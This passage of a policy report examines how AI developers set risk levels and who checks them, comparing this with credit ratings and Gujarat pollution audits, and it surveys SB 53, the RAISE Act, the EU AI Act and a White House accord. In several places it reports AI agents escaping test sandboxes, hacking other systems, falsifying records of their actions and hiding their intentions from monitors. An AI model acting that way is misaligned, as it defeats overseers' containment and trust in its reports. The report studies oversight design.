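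The monitor for misbehaviour can also interrupt people whose work has nothing to do with security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if a business has built Astra into its own software.

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate monitor can stop many more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose people give a model a million tasks, of which 100 are attacks, and the monitor stops 90% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. It stops 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate tasks, or about 111 legitimate tasks for every attack. This is worthwhile if each attack could shut down a hospital and each interruption wastes ten minutes, but less so if many of the interrupted users were about to repair a flaw that an attacker will find next week.

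A company that counts only its own costs will overlook much of this burden. In the invented example, the safeguards cost 20 units and averted 1,000 units of harm, so society gained from them above a probability of 2%. If they also did 30 units of damage to defenders, the cut-off would be

(20 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

The case for choosing the higher risk level when in doubt still holds, but it is less overwhelming, and it weakens further if attackers can get similar abilities from another model. Giving trusted defenders delayed access reduces the burden without lowering the risk level, provided the company approves them quickly. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

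### Safety cases as an alternative to fixed levels

A developer could write a safety case for each model instead of applying the safeguards attached to a level. The safety case would be an argument that the model is acceptably safe with particular safeguards in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can be deadly.

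A safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, the sandbox would contain it if it did, and monitoring would reveal an escape in time to stop it. Suppose that each of these protections has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But suppose a model inclined to cause harm would always hide its intentions from the monitors. Two of the protections would then fail together, and the risk would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, ten times higher. A list of required safeguards can include all three protections without anyone asking how they depend on one another. In a good safety case, the developer has to explain this dependence, which matters more as models such as Astra get better at concealing their reasoning.

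Another advantage is that if OpenAI had needed a safety case before starting the July tests, someone would have had to explain why the sandbox would hold and how staff would notice if it didn't.

Two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had made a wider argument for the method. It recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases, help outside reviewers to develop, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. In *Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help to demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but set out open questions about how to write and use them.

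On 28 September OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press, the guidelines include these steps:

- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
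- Senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the case also triggers a plan to pause the runs it affects.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
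- After a serious incident, the company publishes its findings and the changes it has made.

The guidelines would let the head of safety stop a run alone. This veto would be a real change, because under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. NASA had no such check when Mulloy waived his own launch constraint. But all the named reviewers work for OpenAI, and senior research managers are also responsible for the training runs. The company wants to include safety in their performance reviews, which may help if it counts as much as meeting deadlines.

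OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. Boeing's formal analysis of the 737 MAX failed because it depended on a mistaken assumption about pilots, and a safety case could contain a similar mistake about a model. The dissent report is the most promising protection against this, if its author has the time and knowledge to find the weak assumption. Feakins and colleagues argue that the foundations of AI safety cases need rethinking.

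Fixed levels also let outsiders check for a named safeguard, as the Midas Project did in February. A safety case gives them less to check unless the developer states in advance how much risk it will accept and what evidence would count. Google DeepMind already combines the two methods by using capability levels to decide when it needs a safety case. This keeps a fixed trigger while letting the developer fit the safeguards to the model, and it seems safer than abolishing the levels.

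### Rewriting the rule when it starts to bind

Eleven days after announcing Astra's possible rating, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The framework's rules for Critical models had never applied to any model, so critics can object that the company began to rewrite them as soon as they became burdensome.

The policy's history gives this objection some weight. OpenAI once said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it allowed itself to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported, and experts disagreed about whether the new version was an improvement. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded important areas of risk and had published an incomplete list of its changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial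 Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI can reply that it has always described the policy as "a living document", and that most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer fits its systems, as Constantin reports. A better defence is that OpenAI applied the old rule to Astra first, justifying the release by its safeguards rather than by the exception for rivals' models. Most of the changes announced since then have been stricter, such as monitoring models below Critical during training. The old policy also did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI had to write something new whatever its motives.

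The objection therefore has more force against future revisions than against the Astra decision. OpenAI could still remove a duty the next time it becomes inconvenient, without approval from anyone outside the company. OpenAI has itself called for rules that it could not rewrite alone. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out the company's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. By the start of December, OpenAI had also proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. It suggested that the first check should cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

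OpenAI is still revising its Preparedness Framework and, as of early December, has not published a new version. In September, it was still putting its training guidelines into practice and working on a separate framework to codify them. In November, it published a fuller account of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It now trains models without an internet connection and can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of what OpenAI has worked out since August about handling a Critical model appears only in separate posts and guidelines, which it can change without amending the Preparedness Framework.

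## Mortgage ratings and pollution audits: how paying the rater changes the rating

OpenAI rated Astra Critical although a lower rating would have saved it time and money. But a single decision is weak evidence of how raters usually behave when they gain from a lenient rating. Two other industries offer far more ratings to study. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, until researchers changed the arrangement for about half of the factories in an experiment.

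### What a triple-A rating was worth

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it divides the pool into slices called tranches. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche, so the highest can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade each tranche by how likely investors are to get their money back, and triple-A is the top grade. Before the crisis, agencies typically gave triple-A to 80–95% of a deal built from subprime loans (those made to borrowers with weak credit).

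Like an AI risk level, a credit rating determined what other people had to do. Many pension funds and insurers could buy only securities above a certain grade. Bank regulators used ratings to set how much capital, or money of its own, a bank needed to absorb losses. Under a 2001 American rule, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of triple-A mortgage securities, but $8 for triple-B and $16 for double-B.

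The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, concluded that banks could not have marketed these mortgage securities without the rating agencies' approval. A credit rating that is too high is like an AI risk level that is too low, because both remove protections that the actual risk requires.

### How banks shopped for ratings

The bank that sold a mortgage security paid for its rating, so rating agencies had to win business from the companies whose products they judged. Hamilton (2011), summarising a Senate report on the financial crisis, describes this as a strong incentive to inflate ratings.

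One advantage of having issuers pay was that every investor could see the ratings for free. If investors had to pay, each would prefer to let someone else do it. Even if they had paid, they might not have demanded strict ratings, because a bank that bought a triple-A security needed less capital whether or not the security deserved the grade.

Issuers could also compare agencies before hiring one. They invited agencies to preview the loans and give a preliminary opinion, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified that issuers typically chose the agency "with the lowest standards", as *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* reports.

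Rating shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that a security does not deserve triple-A, and that each of three agencies has a 20% chance of giving it that grade by mistake. An issuer that hired one at random would get triple-A 20% of the time. If it asks all three and hires the kindest, and their mistakes are independent, it will get triple-A

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the time. An AI developer could produce the same effect by commissioning several outside assessments and publishing only the most reassuring one.

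Agencies that lose business this way also have a reason to relax their standards. *Testimony of Mark Froeba* (2010) describes analysts at Moody's, where Froeba had worked, who feared losing their jobs if they harmed its market share. Witt (2010), a former managing director at Moody's, agreed that management focused on market share and profit margins, but thought that this "glaring conflict of interest" made the agencies too popular as scapegoats. The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, and most of the increase came from rating complex securities, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

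### Moody's downgrades 83% of a year's top ratings

In 2006 Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% were later downgraded. *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2010) gives these figures and adds that only four American corporations had a triple-A rating from Moody's at the time of the commission's hearing.

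The problem extended beyond a single year's mortgage securities. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from triple-A. A downgrade means that the agency changed its opinion, not that investors lost money. But triple-A securities should withstand hard times, so an agency should rarely downgrade them within a year or two.

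Correcting the ratings also caused damage. Senate investigators concluded that the sudden mass downgrades were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Investors and banks had planned around the old ratings, and many had to adjust at the same time.

### Were the agencies biased or mistaken?

The downgrades show that the ratings were too high, but not why. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive said the company was not satisfied with how its ratings had performed, but argued that they would have held up if the economy had not worsened so much. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, since house prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007. The Senate investigators also found that agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market had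 started to collapse.

Much of the harm could still have come from an honest mistake about how likely securities were to fail together. Banks pooled triple-B tranches from many mortgage securities into new products called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided these into tranches too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains in its chapter on CDOs that the agencies believed that if one security in the pool failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose a pool contains ten securities, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the top tranche loses money only if at least five fail. If they fail independently, the chance of a loss is about 0.16%. If a fall in house prices would make all ten fail together, the chance is 10%, about 60 times higher. An analyst who sincerely believed the lower figure would have had good reason to rate the tranche highly.

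Some of the banks appear to have believed the ratings too. Merrill Lynch kept billions of dollars of "super-safe" mortgage securities and lost heavily on them. A bank that knew its ratings were false would have tried harder to sell these securities, although the commission also found that Merrill's senior managers learned of the holdings late.

Researchers cannot separate bias from honest error by counting downgrades, because both lead to ratings that are too high. They need to compare ratings made under different commercial interests but on equally difficult tasks. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that come close to this comparison.

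Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that rated CDOs was closer to the business side than the team that monitored them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference in accuracy helped predict later downgrades. If the agency had simply failed to understand CDOs, both teams should have made similar mistakes.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Different methods could explain why one agency gave higher ratings overall, but not obviously why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake. The study covered company ratings, so it is stronger evidence for a general effect of payment on ratings than for any particular claim about mortgages.

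Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping and found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and more severely. We would expect this if some issuers had asked several agencies for ratings and used only the highest. They called the evidence suggestive, since tranches with one rating may have been riskier for other reasons.

Together these studies make it likely that payment biased the ratings, but they do not show how much of the 83% it explains. The commission blamed both flawed computer models and pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, but did not say how much each contributed. It may be impossible to separate the two fully, because a company that profits from lenient ratings has little reason to pay for a better model. The commission found that Moody's lacked the resources to do its job properly despite record profits. Similarly,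 the AI company in the invented example at the start would not pay for a test whose benefit to society justified its price.

The crisis did not lead to a test of another way to pay for ratings. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront, but issuers still paid. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, had done little to change who paid by April 2011, according to Insurance Journal. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors, so they designed and tested one.

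### Gujarat's auditors report what factories want

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the water and air leaving the plant. Before the experiment, every plant hired and paid its own auditor.

The court had included some safeguards. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Judging by audit prices, these rules seem to have achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

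Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of the eligible plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The study covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010, with 233 under the new system and 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees |
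| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers' |

The engineers came from colleges that never audited these plants commercially. They made unannounced repeat visits, called back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

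Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85% within them. So 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The false readings also clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so the auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without attracting attention.

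### Effects on false reports and on pollution

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly 5. It did not eliminate them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it worked under the new system. Poor equipment or badly trained staff would have caused similar mistakes under both systems, so Duflo and colleagues could separate incentives from incompetence much more clearly than anyone has for mortgage ratings.

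The researchers also measured emissions at the plants about six months after the last audits, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

This result is less secure than the one on reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

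The regulator's penalties explain why honest reports mainly affected the worst polluters. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit faced little risk of a penalty even if its auditor was honest, so its owners had little reason to cut pollution.

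Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions. They also measured only two years, and thought auditors might later start to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show what each one contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few for clear results.

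The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, despite a falling trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, unless something else changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system when engineers had recently checked one of their readings there, probably because the auditors realised that someone might check again.

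The researchers doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who got a higher fee without any checks could keep the extra money. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants could choose whom to rehire. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

A government that copied only the central pool therefore could not expect an 80% cut in false reports. The new fee was also almost twice the old average price, so the experiment did not test the change of payer alone. Its auditors had enough money to do the work, no client to please and a real chance of being caught.

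### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not apply to other industries. The clearest difference between AI and pollution is that AI ratings are harder to check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no agreed instrument for measuring dangerous capability. As with Claude Opus 4, the way testers draw out and count answers can nearly double a model's score. Two honest assessors could therefore differ widely, so a gap between their ratings would not show that either was biased.

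An accuracy bonus would be even harder to copy, because it requires a true value to compare each assessment with. If a regulator instead paid AI assessors for agreeing with a second assessor, both would earn the most by using the most conventional method, even if that method missed the same dangers every time.

Back-checks could still work for part of an assessment. A second team could rerun a fixed test with the same tools and number of attempts, and catch a developer or assessor that had misreported the score. Rerunning the test could not settle what the score meant or which safeguards the developer then had to apply, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

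Errors also take different lengths of time to surface in each field. The engineers in Gujarat checked a reading within days, and borrowers who stopped paying exposed bad mortgage ratings within a year or two. A wrong AI rating may never come to light if no attacker tries to exploit the model. Its developer may then take the absence of attacks as proof that the rating was right, as NASA's managers did with safe Shuttle flights.

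Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. But few people can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hardened network. If there are only three or four suitable assessors, a developer can expect each of them to assess it again and has a reason to seek favor with all of them.

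Other parts of the reform could be adopted even if nobody could verify the assessments afterwards. A central body could choose and pay the assessor, and developers could be required to disclose every assessment they commission, which would make it much harder to shop for a favourable one. The case for such changes may be stronger in AI than in mortgages, because AI developers usually assign the risk level themselves. That puts them closer to Boeing, whose own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. But someone would also have to act on a more honest AI rating. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that the regulator was likely to punish.

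## Who checks a risk rating: developers, outside assessors and governments

Gujarat's High Court required outside audits of plants with high pollution potential. American lawmakers have not gone as far with AI. In California and New York, developers choose their own models' risk levels, and state law mainly requires them to publish their method and follow it. The European Union has given its officials more power, including to test models themselves. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

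| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Can the checker change the level? | What may follow a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own review | The developer | Everything the company has | Yes | The company's leadership decides |
| California's SB 53 | The state | Published documents, summaries of internal risk assessments, reports of incidents and from staff | No | The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
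| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state, partly with money from large developers | Published documents and incident reports | No, though the state can make rules | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The EU | Documents on request, and the model itself | Not the developer's own level, but the EU can demand more safeguards | Limits on sale, withdrawal of the model, fines |
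| White House accord | The company | Not defined | No | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |
| Voluntary testing | The developer invites the tester and sometimes pays | What the developer allows | No | The tester may publish, if the terms allow it |

### Following a framework and rating correctly

A law can require a developer to follow its own published framework, or it can require the developer to assess the danger properly. Suppose a company's framework reserves the higher risk level for models that can design a new pandemic virus without help. The company tests a model honestly, finds that it cannot do this, and releases it with few safeguards. A novice then uses the model to make a known pathogen. The company followed its framework, so it broke only the duty to assess the danger properly.

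The first duty still covers some wrong ratings. If managers had ignored company tests that put the model over the threshold, the company would have departed from its framework. But this duty does not cover a threshold that was set in the wrong place, and it is hard to enforce where a framework leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

### California: publish a framework and keep to it

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it excludes a model trained with fewer, even if that model is dangerous. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

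The developer has to describe how it approaches ten subjects. One is the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, so the developer chooses them. Another is the use of third parties to assess risk. For each new model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and report how far third parties took part, but it does not have to involve any.

The closest the law comes to requiring correct ratings is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule by hiding a bad test result and announcing a low risk level. The law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a company that underrated a model in this way would not break the rule.

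Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation, and it is not always clear what counts as one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is "legally unclear" what breaches a developer's own framework. A court would have to settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics read the same clause differently.

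The state sees little of the evidence behind a rating. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years, which would help a later investigation. Employees who assess the risk of critical incidents may be a better source, because they are the most likely to know that a rating is wrong. The law protects them if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General.

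Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported either from the attack on Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to draw out that behaviour. Some of the agents in July learned to falsify records of their actions. Whether that met the definition is debatable, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. California based its lawsuit over the attack on older, general laws.

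An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required safeguards subject to outside audit, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### California's voluntary auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on outside assessment of AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", assessors that the state recognises as competent to judge AI risks. An express provision makes hiring one optional for developers.

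A developer that hires an outside assessor chooses the assessor and can pay it at market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. That condition rules out the crudest form of bias, but the assessor still has a reason to please a client who might return, which is why the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. The state can withdraw its recognition from an assessor with a conflict of interest, but it does not assign assessors to developers.

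Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* summarises a June version of the bill, which barred registered auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it.

BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813 in a letter to the bill's author. It argued that methods for auditing AI still vary too much for a state to endorse particular auditors, and that the bill required no minimum experience, track record or independent check of an auditor's methods. Official recognition could then make a weak assessor look credible to customers and courts. BSA represents companies that such audits would burden, including OpenAI and Microsoft. But its point about competence is sound, because a poor audit can do harm by reassuring people who would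 otherwise have checked for themselves.

OpenAI itself was more supportive once the bills became law. According to CIO Dive, the company called them a step in the right direction and said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

The audits may also become less voluntary in practice. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. BSA objected that companies might feel obliged to commission audits as a defence. That pressure could lead to more outside checks, but it also gives developers a reason to choose an assessor who is likely to approve.

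### New York drops a requirement for outside audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk writes that the amendments brought it more in line with California's law. Developers must publish frameworks that explain how they set risk thresholds, so New York too leaves the thresholds to them. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lawmakers say they aim "to create more transparency", with safety depending partly on developers' "due care".

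Lawmakers removed the strongest outside check from New York's RAISE Act before finalizing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

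New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers help fund the office's work but cannot choose who does it, a separation similar to that created by the central pool in Gujarat. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. In November the office opened its register of large developers, and the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

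For now, the office will mainly receive information. It has no power to change a model's risk level, but Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such a rule would matter more than a new reporting duty, because it could bind developers whatever risk level they had chosen. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

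### The European Union can test a model itself

The EU's AI Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a class with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative. No other public body described here can move a model up a class against its developer's wishes. But the class includes models of very different ability, so it does not settle which safeguards a particular model needs.

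Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A company cannot meet these duties just by following a weak framework of its own. They are the closest thing in force to a duty to rate models correctly, but the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, so a company that tested a model carefully and reached the wrong conclusion would have a defence.

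Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. In the Code's safety chapter, from July 2025, they promise to define measurable, capability-based risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Astra has already reached the top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company would need a further tier, or some other standard of acceptable risk, to satisfy the Code.

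The Code also asks for independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer selects the evaluator, so the Code addresses evaluators' competence better than their incentives.

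The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for an evaluation and to request access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can demand more safeguards without first persuading the company that its rating was wrong.

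The size of the fine makes a large difference to a company's incentives. In the invented example at the start, safeguards cost a company 20 units and under-rating a dangerous model would cost it 100, so it gained from rating up only above a 20% chance that the model belonged in the higher level. Let a unit be worth one million dollars or euros, and suppose that a company is certain to pay the maximum fine if it under-rates a model. California's fine for one violation adds 1 unit, and the cut-off becomes

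20 ÷ (100 + 1) = 19.8%.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU €600 million, and its cut-off would be

20 ÷ (100 + 600) = 2.9%,

which is close to society's 2%. No fine is certain, however. If the EU caught and fully fined one under-rating in ten, the cut-off would be 12.5%.

The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contained and tested their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts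 research. If they are right, the EU can act on a wrong rating once a model is on sale, but not during development, when a wrong rating can leave the model poorly guarded, as happened at OpenAI in July.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

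- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duty of either kind. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The external auditor's job is to assess whether the controls work. Monitoring capabilities is one of those controls, so a thorough auditor might ask whether the company had rated a model correctly, but an auditor could also check only whether staff had followed the procedure.

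The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably use, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

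Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might review controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord's terms clearly leave these points out. The accord also leaves companies free to shop for a lenient auditor, as issuers of mortgage securities could shop for ratings.

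### Voluntary testing before release

The US government also examines some models before the public can use them. In June 2026, Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). In September, policy advocates asked the White House to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders could not tell what the testers looked for or how they would respond if they found that a company had rated a model too low.

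Government institutes have been testing models for longer than that. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.6 Sol. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they don't depend on developers' fees, but they do depend on developers' cooperation. A developer that disliked one report could offer less access for the next. Private testers such as Irregular and Apollo Research also depend on that cooperation, and they are less protected if they lose a client.

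These tests can produce evidence against a developer's conclusion without changing it. The American institute's results on long hacking tasks, for example, did not change OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

The clearest case of an outsider questioning a risk level is METR's disagreement with Anthropic in 2026 over the threshold for automated research. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic declined to apply it, even after METR had examined the company's internal data.

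METR had far better access than most outsiders, but it could only publish its findings, not raise the risk level. Anthropic also kept much of the evidence out of the public version. METR may have had more influence on the rule than on the level, since Anthropic's new wording in July addressed an objection METR had raised earlier.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more power than METR when it reviewed Boeing's repaired 737 MAX. FAA staff objected to how Boeing had classified two computer faults, and Boeing moved both to the most severe class and changed the design. The FAA's engineers may have argued no better than METR's researchers, but Boeing could not sell the aircraft without FAA approval.

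### Grading twelve developers' frameworks

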